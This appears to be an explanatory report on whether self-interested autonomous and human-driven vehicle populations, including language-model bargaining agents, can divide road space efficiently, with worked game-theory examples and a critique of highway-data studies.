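# Collective rationality among self-interested language-model agents bargaining over shared road space

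## The question and the concepts it needs

In mixed-autonomy traffic, autonomous vehicles (AVs) and human-driven vehicles (HVs) share a road. Each population would travel faster with more of the road to itself, so the two compete for space. Mixing can also slow them down, because the headway a vehicle needs may depend on what it is following. Headway is the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle passing it. An AV can exchange data with another AV and follow it closely, but it has no such link with an HV and needs more room behind one. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025), a simulation study, assumed minimum headways of 1 second for an AV behind an AV, 1.25 seconds for an AV behind an HV, and 1.5 seconds for an HV behind anything.

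With these numbers, the order of the vehicles matters. Suppose two AVs and two HVs alternate along the road, so that each vehicle follows one of the other type. The four headways add up to 1.25 + 1.5 + 1.25 + 1.5 = 5.5 seconds. If the AVs keep to one part of the road's width and the HVs to the other, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5 seconds. This frees about 9% of the road without shortening the headway any vehicle keeps behind a given type of leader. To go as fast as they did in the mix, the HVs need 3/5.5 of the road, or 55%, and the AVs need 2/5.5, or 36%. An even split would leave the HVs slower than before and give them a reason to move back into the AVs' part of the road.

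Can two populations that each care only about their own speed settle on a division of the road that benefits both, with nobody imposing it? Researchers in this field call such an outcome collective rationality. Jia Li, Di Chen and Michael Zhang report finding it in a mathematical model (2022), in recordings of real traffic (2025) and in a simulation with AVs that learn by trial and error (2025). In the autumn of 2026, Zhou, Chen and Li had two language-model agents, one speaking for each population, bargain over the road in words and numbers, first in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) and again in *Sharing the Road* (2026).

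### Density, headway and speed

Traffic density is the number of vehicles on a given length of lane at one instant. Flow, the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, is density multiplied by speed. Speed falls as density rises because vehicles are closer together but drivers still want the same time to react. At 25 vehicles per kilometre, each has 40 metres of road, and a driver who wants a headway of 1.5 seconds can travel at 96 km/h. At 50 vehicles per kilometre, each has 20 metres, and the same driver must slow to 48 km/h. Short headways are valuable because they allow higher speeds at the same density. With 20 metres of road, a driver content with a 1-second headway could travel at 72 km/h.

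On a nearly empty road, other vehicles stop affecting a driver's speed, and the speed limit and the vehicle itself determine what engineers call the free-flow speed. The University of Idaho's *Special Speed & Density Conditions* defines jam density as the density at which traffic stands still. The oldest formula relating speed to density is a straight line that Greenshields proposed in 1935: speed = free-flow speed × (1 − density / jam density). According to an excerpt in the University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationships*, Greenshields had only about six measurements near free-flow speed and one from congested traffic.

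Type sensitivity is the tendency to keep a different gap depending on the kind of vehicle ahead, and it accounts for the whole 9% in the example. Sorting the vehicles would free no road if AVs and HVs differed only in their average headways. For example, if AVs kept 1 second behind every vehicle and HVs kept 1.5 seconds, the total would be 5 seconds in any order.

It is unclear how much real vehicles adjust their headways to the type of vehicle ahead. Chen and colleagues write that data on current AVs are lacking and that their AV headways are mostly assumptions. They assume that human drivers follow AVs and other humans at the same distance, but the literature review in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) lists three studies in which human drivers followed AVs more closely. If HVs kept 1.3 seconds behind an AV, the alternating order would need 5.1 seconds,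 and separating the types would save only a tenth of a second instead of half a second. Trucks may have the opposite effect. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers in a simulator kept longer gaps behind trucks, though a model of close following improved when the preferred time gap varied by driver and not when it varied by leading vehicle.

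Not all AVs follow closely, either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the driving software Autoware.Universe behind a lead vehicle 120 times. The software's median minimum headway while cruising was 8.51 seconds, compared with the study's upper bound of 2.2 seconds for normal driving.

### Equilibrium and efficiency

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A small game with invented speeds shows that the two ideas are independent. Each population either keeps to its own part of the road or spreads out over all of it. If either one spreads out, the traffic mixes and everybody travels at 50 km/h. Each cell gives the AVs' speed and then the HVs'.

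| | HVs keep to their part | HVs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **AVs keep to their part** | 60, 55 | 50, 50 |
| **AVs spread out** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The game has two equilibria. One is orderly separation, since a population that spreads out drops to 50. The other is both populations spreading out, since a population that withdraws alone to its own part gains nothing while the other population is still everywhere. The second equilibrium is worse for both, and self-interest does not by itself determine which one they reach.

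Suppose instead that a population that spreads out while the other keeps to its part travels at 70 km/h, and the other slows to 40. Each population then does better by spreading out, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to spread out and travel at 50, even though they could have travelled at 60 and 55 if both had kept to their parts. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is commonly taken to illustrate a conflict between individual and group rationality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Whether self-interested drivers can sustain an orderly road therefore depends largely on what a population gains by taking space from one that holds back. A model has to assume this gain, so it must be measured in a simulation or on a real road.

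### Bargaining, disagreement and delay

The speeds of 60 and 55 in the table represent one of many possible divisions. Moving the boundary slightly might change them to 58 and 57, which would also be an equilibrium and equally efficient. Choosing among such divisions is a bargaining problem, in which two parties can both gain by cooperating in more than one way but disagree about which way is best. Nash (1950) gave the subject its mathematical form in *The Bargaining Problem*.

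The disagreement outcome is what the parties get if they fail to agree. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. In the road example it is mixed traffic at 50 km/h, and neither side has reason to accept less. If HVs could count on 56 km/h without a deal, they would have no reason to accept the offer of 55. Nash assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He proved that only one agreement satisfies a few plausible conditions, and that it is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. If speed is the measure of satisfaction, a division at 60 and 55 km/h yields 10 × 5 = 50 and one at 58 and 57 yields 8 × 7 = 56, so Nash's rule ranks the second higher.

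Real bargainers may not reach that outcome. Suppose two people each write down a claim on $100. If the claims sum to $100 or less, each person receives their claim; otherwise both get nothing. Claims of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, as are 70 and 30, or 99 and 1. Claims of 100 and 100 are also an equilibrium, even though both people get nothing, because neither can do better by lowering their own claim while the other still demands the full $100.

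Delay gives bargainers a reason to settle, because each round of waiting multiplies an outcome's value by a discount factor. The language-model experiments use a factor of 0.9, so half the road is worth 0.5 in the first round, 0.405 in the third and about 0.33 in the fifth. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that when two players with such discount factors take turns proposing how to divide a pie, only one of the many possible divisions is consistent with rational play at every stage. The first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the pie, where d₁ is that player's discount factor and d₂ is the other player's. If both factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other player about 47%.

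### Agents that read their goals and agents that learn them

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is such a model inside a program that turns its replies into actions. The program sends the model a description of the situation, a role and a goal. The model writes an answer, and the program extracts a decision from it, such as a number, then sends the new situation for the next turn. The goal is written in ordinary language. In the competitive condition of *Sharing the Road*, the AVs' agent receives this instruction: "Try to get as much road share as possible for Autonomous Vehicles". The discount factor is also given as a sentence in its instructions. Zhou and colleagues do not train the model on the results of its negotiations, so how well it pursues the goal and how it interprets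 a word like "fair" depend on what it learned beforehand.

Deep reinforcement learning starts from a number. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Chen and colleagues used a variety called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

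Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket measures how far the old estimate was off, α sets how much of that error to correct at once, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Deep" refers to the neural network that replaces a table of estimates, since traffic has too many possible states to list. For the AVs in this study, the reward was the vehicle's own speed minus a penalty for changing lanes. Such an agent has no instruction to interpret, and its self-interest is exactly what the formula rewards.

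### What "collective rationality" means

People use "collective rationality" in at least three ways. It can mean maximizing the group's total, reaching a Pareto-efficient outcome, or reaching a Pareto-efficient outcome that is also an equilibrium among self-interested parties. Chen and colleagues use the third definition for traffic. We can see how the three differ by adding a lopsided division to the earlier example, with as many AVs as HVs, and letting either population restore mixed traffic by spreading out.

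| Outcome | AV speed | HV speed | Average | Largest total? | Pareto efficient? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed traffic | 50 | 50 | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| Moderate division | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lopsided division | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

A planner who wants the highest total picks the lopsided division. This division is also Pareto efficient, because any other row would slow the AVs down. But it will not last, because the HVs do better in mixed traffic and can cause it by themselves. Only the moderate division is both efficient and stable.

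Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Weirich for the term "collective rationality", but his own standard is none of these three. In *Collective Rationality*, Weirich (2009) holds that a group's act is rational if its members' acts are. Efficiency is a goal for the group, but it is required only when conditions are ideal for joint action and the agents have prepared for it rationally. Martin Peterson's review of the book explains that each member directly controls only its own act, so rational individuals may be unable to maximise what the group gets overall. In *Collective Rationality's Roots*, Weirich (2014) denies that individual and collective rationality genuinely conflict. By his standard, drivers stuck in fully mixed traffic could be collectively rational, provided each responds sensibly to the others. The traffic definition is stricter and rules that out whenever a better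 division exists. It also relies on Nash equilibrium, which Weirich wants to replace with a broader concept called strategic equilibrium.

The US National Science Foundation funds their work through a project on mixed-autonomy networks led by Li and Zhang, and both language-model papers acknowledge its support. TRAC's page for *Fostering Collective Rationality Among Self-Interested Agents* gives the project's core hypothesis, which is that self-interested agents can arrive at collective rationality "in broad scenarios". TRAC, a transportation research centre in Washington State, explains the term there as decisions that "maximize overall, shared benefits", which sounds like the group's total. The team's technical papers use the equilibrium definition, and the choice of definition affects what would count as evidence. A road on which AVs gain 30 km/h and HVs lose 5 would confirm the hypothesis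 on TRAC's wording, if that means the total, but would fail the papers' test.

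## A game-theoretic model of two populations dividing a road

Models of roads with two kinds of vehicle have often assumed how the vehicles divide the space. Logghe and Immers (2008), for example, assumed that trucks squeeze into as few lanes as they can without losing speed, and that cars take the rest. *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) calls this a strong assumption, since trucks and cars may well compete for the same space. *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2022) instead models the division as the outcome of a game.

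### Players, bids and speeds

The game has two players, one deciding for all the AVs and the other for all the HVs. Each player wants the highest speed for its own vehicles. Each names the share of the road it wants, a number from 0 to 1, and does so only once.

Call the AVs population 1 and the HVs population 2. Their densities over the whole road are ρ₁ and ρ₂, and their bids are p₁ and p₂. A population that keeps to half the road's width is twice as dense there as it would be over the full width, so its density within its own share is ρ₁/p₁ or ρ₂/p₂. The nominal speed function, u₁ or u₂, gives the speed at which vehicles of one type travel at a given density among their own kind. The payoffs are:

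- If p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, the bids fit on the road and traffic separates. The AVs travel at u₁(ρ₁/p₁) and the HVs at u₂(ρ₂/p₂).
- If p₁ + p₂ > 1, the bids clash and traffic mixes fully. Everybody travels at one common speed, v.

A player with a larger share of the road travels faster, as long as the two bids add up to no more than the whole road. Bids of 0.4 and 0.5 would leave a tenth of the road empty, and either player could go faster by claiming it, so no separated equilibrium leaves road unclaimed.

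### The speed of mixed traffic

The speed v is the one at which the road needed by all the vehicles adds up to exactly the road available. The model expresses type sensitivity with four scaling parameters: a₁ for an AV behind an AV, a₂ for an AV behind an HV, b₁ for an HV behind an AV, and b₂ for an HV behind an HV. A parameter of 1 means the normal gap. A parameter of 0.8 means the vehicle needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much room to travel at the same speed.

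Write D₁(v) for the density at which AVs among themselves travel at speed v, and D₂(v) for the same quantity for HVs. In mathematical terms these are the inverses of the nominal speed functions. With ρ = ρ₁ + ρ₂, the mixed speed is the v that solves

(1/ρ) × [ (ρ₁/D₁(v)) × (ρ₁/a₁ + ρ₂/a₂) + (ρ₂/D₂(v)) × (ρ₁/b₁ + ρ₂/b₂) ] = 1

This is the refined form from Chen and colleagues' study of traffic data. The 2022 original used a single nominal speed function for both populations. In both forms, the products of densities imply that vehicles are in random order, so in an even mix half of the AVs follow an HV. The alternating column of two AVs and two HVs in the opening example was a worse case because every AV followed an HV. If those vehicles were in random order, separating them would save just under 5% of the road instead of 9%.

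Three more quantities follow from v. The minimum road share is the share at which a population travels exactly as fast as in the mix:

m₁ = ρ₁/D₁(v) and m₂ = ρ₂/D₂(v)

No population has reason to accept less, because it can always force mixed traffic by bidding high. What remains after both minimum shares is the cooperation surplus, s = 1 − m₁ − m₂. The split factor λ, between 0 and 1, says how much of it goes to the AVs:

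p₁ = m₁ + λs and p₂ = m₂ + (1 − λ)s

If the surplus is negative, the road has no room for both minimum shares. At least one population would then be slower in separated traffic and would overbid, so fully mixed traffic is the only equilibrium. This equilibrium is also Pareto efficient, because every separated division slows at least one population. If the surplus is positive, separated traffic can make both populations faster.

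### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic short. Speed is expressed as a fraction of free-flow speed, and density as a fraction of jam density. For both populations, speed equals 1 minus density, which is Greenshields' linear relation. Each population has a density of 0.3. HVs ignore the type of the vehicle ahead, while AVs have a scaling parameter of 1 when following AVs and 0.8 when following HVs.

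Since D(v) = 1 − v, the equation becomes

(1/0.6) × [ 0.3/(1 − v) × (0.3 + 0.375) + 0.3/(1 − v) × (0.3 + 0.3) ] = 1

The left side simplifies to 0.6375/(1 − v), so v = 0.3625. Each minimum share is 0.3/0.6375 = 0.471. The two shares sum to 0.941, leaving a surplus of 0.059.

In mixed traffic, the HVs take up 0.471 of the road and the AVs take up 0.529, because half of the AVs keep extra room behind an HV. Separated from the HVs, the AVs would need only 0.471, and the difference is the surplus. If the two populations divide it evenly, each has half the road, a density of 0.6 within its half, and a speed of 0.40, which is about 10% faster than in mixed traffic. If the AVs take the whole surplus, they travel at 0.433 and the HVs stay at 0.3625. The model allows any division from the AVs taking the whole surplus to the HVs taking it all. It does not predict which division will occur, so researchers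 have to estimate λ from traffic recordings or simulations.

The gain in speed also depends on how busy the road is. With these scaling parameters and equal numbers of AVs and HVs, the surplus is 0.059 of the road at any density, but extra space raises speed less on a quiet road. At a total density of 0.2, an even division raises speed from 0.7875 to 0.80. At 0.9, close to a standstill, it raises speed from 0.044 to 0.10. If only a tenth of the vehicles are AVs, the surplus falls to 0.022.

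The example depends entirely on type sensitivity. Let A be the average room an AV needs in the mix divided by the room it needs behind another AV, and let B be the corresponding ratio for HVs. The equation for v then reduces to A × m₁ + B × m₂ = 1. When no vehicle responds to the type of its leader, A and B are both 1 and the minimum shares add up to 1, leaving no surplus, whatever the nominal speed functions are. Responses in the opposite direction to those in the example can make the surplus negative.

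| Response to the vehicle ahead (both densities 0.3) | Mixed speed | Each minimum share | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs need 25% more room behind HVs | 0.3625 | 0.471 | 0.059 |
| The same, and HVs need 20% less room behind AVs | 0.3925 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Nobody responds to type | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AVs ignore type, HVs need 20% less room behind AVs | 0.43 | 0.526 | −0.053 |

In the last row, an even division would still give both populations 0.40, which is slower than the mix. This case is possible, given the studies mentioned earlier in which human drivers followed AVs more closely, and the sign of the surplus has to be measured.

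### Two kinds of equilibrium

A positive surplus shows that an orderly equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. Li and colleagues report that their model has two types of Nash equilibrium, only one of which is always Pareto efficient. The other, fully mixed traffic, remains an equilibrium even when separation would be better for both populations.

In the worked example, suppose both players bid 1. The bids sum to 2, so traffic mixes and everybody travels at 0.3625. If the HVs alone lower their bid to 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and traffic is still mixed. They can end the mixing only by bidding 0, which leaves them no road. The AVs are in the same position, so neither player can do better by lowering its bid alone, as with the two people who each claim the full $100.

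| AVs' bid | HVs' bid | Traffic | AVs' speed | HVs' speed | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Separated | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.529 | 0.471 | Separated | 0.433 | 0.3625 | Yes |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | Mixed | 0.3625 | 0.3625 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Mixed | 0.3625 | 0.3625 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Mixed | 0.3625 | 0.3625 | Yes |

Slight overbidding corrects itself, but larger overbidding can persist. When both players bid 0.52, either can drop to 0.48 and travel at a speed of 0.375, which is faster than in the mix. When both bid 0.6, a player would have to drop to 0.4 to make the bids fit. Its speed would then be 0.25, no faster than in the mix, so neither lowers its bid.

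A careful player would bid between 0.471 and 0.529 rather than 1, because a bid above 0.529 can succeed only if the other population accepts less than its minimum share, which it has no reason to do. But the players must still coordinate on a division, since each may claim the entire surplus. If both bid 0.529, the bids clash, and a player that backs down alone has to drop to 0.471, where it travels at 0.3625, the same speed as in the mix. In a one-shot game, the players have no earlier rounds to learn from and no way to talk.

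Li and colleagues also propose a speed policy that guarantees an efficient equilibrium in all traffic conditions. Such a policy would have little purpose if self-interested agents always reached that equilibrium on their own. The group's later papers differ on how much the model shows. The study of traffic data says it shows that cooperation "can emerge endogenously". Chen and colleagues are more careful in their simulation study, saying that the model demonstrates that collective rationality exists in idealised traffic but does not establish whether realistic traffic can attain it.

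Some of these papers print the payoff rule in a form that may hide the problem. The simulation study and Zhou and colleagues both replace the two bids in the rule with the two minimum shares, so traffic counts as separated whenever there is a surplus. This version leaves out the bad equilibrium, which appears only when the rule uses the bids. They state the rule for traffic already in equilibrium, and it works as a summary of the efficient outcomes, but not as a rule for arbitrary bids. In the worked example, it would give each population a speed of 0.7 when both bid 1, as if each had the whole road to itself.

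### How much the assumptions carry

The model assumes that the players are perfectly rational and know enough to work out their minimum shares. To do this, a population has to know how fast it would travel in a mix that may not currently exist. In the worked example, if both populations overestimate their minimum shares by only 7% and refuse to accept less, their claims add up to more than the whole road and they lose the surplus.

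A more serious assumption is that each population acts as one player. If all the HVs abandon their part of the road, the whole road becomes mixed and they lose what they had gained, but a single driver who crosses over does not have this effect. When the AVs have the whole surplus, they travel at 0.433 and the HVs travel at 0.3625. This division is an equilibrium between the populations, but any one HV driver would go faster by moving in among the AVs. Even under an equal division, where both populations travel at 0.40, an HV driver loses nothing by crossing. The AV that ends up behind that driver is worse off because it has to leave a longer gap.

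AVs have a private reason to stay where they are, because an AV that moved in among the HVs at the even division would need so much room that it would slow to 0.25. In this example, individual choice can sustain only divisions that give the HVs at least half of the surplus, since HV drivers would otherwise gain by crossing. About half of the model's range of efficient equilibria would break down if drivers decided for themselves.

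The model also treats the road as infinitely divisible, while real roads have lanes. In the example, the AVs' share has to lie between 0.471 and 0.529. Two or four lanes can be divided evenly, but on a three-lane road one population would have to accept a single lane and travel at only 0.10, so no division into whole lanes would satisfy both. In their study of traffic data, Chen and colleagues reply that a road share need not correspond to a number of lanes and instead measures how efficiently a population uses the road. This makes the concept easier to apply to data but weakens its connection to the original story, in which two populations bargain over physical width.

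Finally, the model has no car-following dynamics. It compares a fully mixed road with a fully separated one and leaves out the lane changes, braking and waiting for gaps that lead from one to the other. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for turning to simulation. The intermediate states matter because even partial sorting raises speed. In the example, if all vehicles travel at the same speed and q is the fraction of AVs with an HV ahead of them, that speed is 0.40 − 0.075q. It is 0.3625 under random mixing (q = 0.5) and 0.325 under strict alternation (q = 1). An AV platoon, a line of AVs travelling together in a shared lane, also lowers q and frees road space without dividing the road's width. Traffic can therefore gain part of the benefit of sorting without reaching the model's equilibrium.

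### Routing games, where self-interest does worse

In routing games, each driver independently chooses among several routes to a destination. Traffic is in Wardrop equilibrium when no driver could save time by switching routes. Researchers usually judge outcomes by the total travel time of all drivers, not by whether each population gains.

Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, give an example with two roads in which it is best to separate the two kinds of vehicle, but self-interested drivers undo the separation. In a version with invented numbers, there are 10,000 AVs and 1,000 HVs. The upper road always takes an hour. The lower road takes no time for any number of AVs, but each HV on it slows everybody down, and with all 1,000 HVs it also takes an hour. Total travel time is lowest, at 1,000 hours, when the HVs take the upper road and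 the AVs take the lower one. But the lower road is then faster, so HV drivers switch to it until it no longer is. All 11,000 vehicles end up on the lower road and spend an hour each, which is no improvement for the HV drivers and an hour longer for each AV.

Economists call the ratio between these totals, here 11, the price of anarchy. Lazar and colleagues prove that in mixed-autonomy traffic this ratio has no upper limit in general. They obtain a limit by restricting how much the two types can differ in their effect on congestion.

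AVs can increase total delay even though they use road space more efficiently. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, studied self-interested AVs that keep shorter headways and so raise the capacity of the roads they use. If all trips share one origin and one destination, and AVs raise the capacity of every road by the same proportion, replacing HVs with AVs never increases total delay. Otherwise, total delay can rise. In one example, AVs raise the capacity only of a short link between two routes. Drivers crowd onto the link because it saves each of them time, and together they overload the roads at either end. Total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6 when a tenth of the vehicles become autonomous. This is a form of Braess's paradox, in which a new or wider road makes everybody's journey longer. In another example, every road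 gains some capacity, but a fully autonomous network still has more delay than one with no AVs.

Mehr and Horowitz also show that the harm is bounded when the capacity ratio is the same on every road. If delay rises linearly with traffic, total delay can grow by at most a third. These results don't contradict the bargaining model, because an AV in their networks takes up the same amount of capacity whatever vehicle it follows, so there is no type sensitivity and no surplus to divide. Their losses come from the choice between routes, which a single-road model leaves out.

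Unselfish AVs might seem to be the remedy. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, combined selfish human drivers with AVs that each try to minimise everybody's total travel time. They gave the AVs no advantage in headway, which isolates the effect of the goal. The result depends on the network:

- Total travel time never rises if every journey passes through the same points in the same order and the only choice is between parallel roads from one point to the next.
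- It stays the same if all routes take equally long when empty, because selfish and altruistic vehicles then rank the routes identically.
- It can rise if altruism sends AVs down a slow route that no selfish driver would use. Human drivers readjust to the space the AVs have left, and their travel times may improve too little to make up for the time the AVs lose.

In one of Yi and Wei's numerical examples, the total rises until AVs make up about 5% of traffic. They also find that a central planner routing all the AVs would reach the same equilibrium as AVs choosing individually, provided that each further increase in traffic adds at least as much delay as the last.

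*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) comes closer to the problem of sharing a single road. It models a stretch of motorway where an entrance and an exit lie close together. Through traffic in the lane beside the ramps can stay there, among the merging vehicles, or move over. Selfish drivers move over more often than would minimise total delay. The model then adds centrally controlled AVs, which choose first and aim to minimise total delay. In the main example, delay starts to fall only when AVs make up about 60% of the through traffic in that lane, and it reaches its minimum at about 70%.

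The first threshold equals the fraction of drivers who would have stayed in the lane if there had been no AVs, which explains the long wait before the total improves. Below the threshold, each AV that stays lets one more human driver move over, so the traffic in each lane doesn't change. Above it, no human drivers are left in the lane to move over, and the AVs that stay there have longer delays than they would have had in all-human traffic. The total then improves at the expense of one population, which would not meet the definition of collective rationality used for road sharing.

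## What human drivers do: highway recordings and a laboratory experiment

The game-theoretic model does not determine whether drivers reach an efficient division or how they split the surplus. Chen and colleagues investigated both questions using recordings of a Californian highway, with cars as one population and trucks as the other. Every driver was human, so the study tests the model's account of two populations sharing a road but provides no direct evidence about AVs.

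### Cars and trucks on Interstate 80

The recordings come from NGSIM, a US government programme that collected traffic data for simulation research. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on top of a 30-storey building filmed about 500 metres of road in Emeryville on 13 April 2005. Software extracted each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. The 45 minutes of data run from the build-up of the afternoon rush hour to full congestion. The filmed stretch had an on-ramp and six lanes, one of them a carpool lane.

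Chen and colleagues used lanes 2 to 4 and worked in five steps:

1. They picked out cases in which one vehicle followed another in the same lane for at least a minute, without hard braking or acceleration, and trimmed ten seconds from each end.
2. They fitted one curve relating speed to density for cars behind cars and another for trucks behind trucks, taking the density from the spacing between the two vehicles. These are the nominal speed functions.
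3. They measured type sensitivity by rescaling each curve until it fitted the mixed pairs. At the same speed, cars needed 2.2 times as much room behind a truck as behind a car. Trucks needed only 38% as much room behind a car as behind another truck.
4. Every half second, they took a snapshot of the road and calculated the density and average speed of each class.
5. From the densities, they computed the speed that fully mixed traffic would have had, and from that speed the minimum road shares and the surplus.

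A snapshot counted as cooperation if the surplus was positive, neither class was slower than the computed mixed speed, and at least one was faster. Chen and colleagues found a positive surplus at every density in the data and cooperation in 13.83% of snapshots. Cooperation was more common at lower densities. The surplus averaged 15% of the road when the classes cooperated and 11% when both travelled at the mixed speed.

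Vehicles changed lanes most often in the cooperative snapshots. Chen and colleagues conjecture that lane changes help traffic use the road's width more efficiently. But lighter traffic makes it easier both to change lanes and to drive fast, so lane changes and speed could rise together without any cooperation.

Chen and colleagues estimated the split factor by finding the value that best reproduced the observed speeds in the cooperative snapshots. That value was 0.81, which gives cars about 81% of the surplus and trucks 19%. If each truck counts as one and a half cars, trucks were only 4% of the traffic, so they received almost five times their proportional share. The researchers suggest that size and weight let trucks claim space more aggressively.

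### Checking the surplus

Trucks were scarce in these lanes. Of the 1,907 pairs left after filtering, 1,830 were cars behind cars, 35 were cars behind trucks, 39 were trucks behind cars and 3 were trucks behind trucks. The truck curve is based on only the 3 truck-behind-truck pairs, with about two minutes of driving in total. The 39 trucks behind cars contribute only about ten seconds each, although the filter should have left at least forty seconds for each pair.

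The published curves also fail to reproduce the published surplus. At 24 km/h, they imply the following spacings from one vehicle to the next:

| Follower | Behind a car | Behind a truck |
|---|---|---|
| **Car** | 16.4 m | 36.3 m |
| **Truck** | 14.2 m | 37.0 m |

In a long line of traffic, cars follow trucks about as often as trucks follow cars. One pair of each kind takes up 36.3 + 14.2 = 50.5 metres. After sorting, each follower would be behind a vehicle of its own kind, and the two pairs would take up 16.4 + 37.0 = 53.4 metres. Sorting would therefore use more road, because trucks lose more by no longer following cars than cars gain by no longer following trucks. The surplus is negative at every speed that both curves cover, from about 13 to 68 km/h.

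The reported size of the surplus is hard to explain even without the doubtful truck data. Trucks are 2.7% of the vehicles in the filtered sample (39 trucks and 1,401 cars). If trucks kept the same distance behind every vehicle, separating them from the cars could free at most about 3% of the road. A 15% surplus would then require trucks to be at least 15% of the traffic. The mixed speed comes from the same equation as the surplus, so this discrepancy also casts doubt on the cooperation rate and the split.

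### What the speeds can establish

The baseline speeds for fully mixed traffic are predicted, so real speeds will sometimes exceed them by chance. If the traffic was always fully mixed, the predictions were right on average, and the errors for cars and trucks were independent, both classes would still exceed their predicted speeds in about a quarter of snapshots. Allowing a margin for error would lower that figure and positively correlated errors would raise it, but a rate of 13.83% is not clearly distinguishable from noise. The noise is probably large for trucks because each snapshot included so few of them. At the average spacing of about 15 metres, the three lanes held about 110 vehicles at a time, of which about three would have been trucks.

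The split factor has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues allowed only values between 0 and 1 and used only snapshots in which neither class was slower than the mixed speed, so the method could not have returned a split that harmed either class. They repeated the estimate on ten subsets of the data and took the close agreement as evidence that the result was not due to chance. But a vehicle in dense traffic needs more than a minute to cross the filmed stretch, so snapshots half a second apart show almost the same vehicles. Because all the snapshots came from one afternoon, the subsets will agree whether or not the result holds on another day.

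The classification also uses only speeds and does not check whether cars and trucks were physically apart, though the recordings include every vehicle's lane and position and would allow this check. The pair counts are weak evidence of sorting. In three pairs, a truck followed another truck, whereas random pairing would produce fewer than one such pair on average.

If trucks did cluster, they may have done so for reasons unrelated to competition for space. Some roads confine trucks to certain lanes, and a heavy truck that accelerates slowly has little use for a fast lane. Chen and colleagues noticed trucks outside lanes 5 and 6 and assumed that the law allowed them there. Car drivers who change lanes to get out from behind a truck fit the model because they are pursuing a higher speed, even if they don't think of it as bargaining. A lane rule would produce the same speeds but doesn't fit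 the model, because it imposes the order from outside.

### The game of chicken

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs themselves and watch cooperation fail as well as succeed. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of people play a driving version of chicken. Two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road. Each can go straight or swerve onto the slow ground beside it, and if both go straight they crash. With invented payoffs in dollars, one driver's earnings might be:

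| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Swerve** | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In chicken, each driver's best reply is the opposite of what the other does, so the game has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other gives way. Both are Pareto efficient, and each driver prefers a different one. Unlike two large overbids in the road-sharing model, both drivers going straight is not an equilibrium, since either gains by swerving alone.

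If the drivers meet repeatedly, they can take turns giving way. Each then averages $0.80 a round, compared with $0.60 if both always swerve. But one driver has to give way first, with no guarantee that the other will do so in return.

### Robot cars and real money

Shirado and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. From home, each person drove a palm-sized robot car along a model road, watching through the car's camera. Leaving the road cut the car's speed by 75%. Each driver's bonus started at $1.50 per round and shrank with time. Drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds earned nothing for that round. Each of the 150 pairs played ten rounds together.

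The main experiment compared four kinds of car. Manual cars only warned the driver of an obstacle. Cars with autobraking also stopped once, after which the driver had to decide what to do. Cars with autosteering swerved at the last moment if the driver had not. The fourth kind had both systems. Both members of a pair always had the same kind of car and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", while their cars were in view of each other.

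Each combination had 15 pairs and thus 150 rounds. The table shows the percentage of rounds that belonged to a sequence of turn-taking.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

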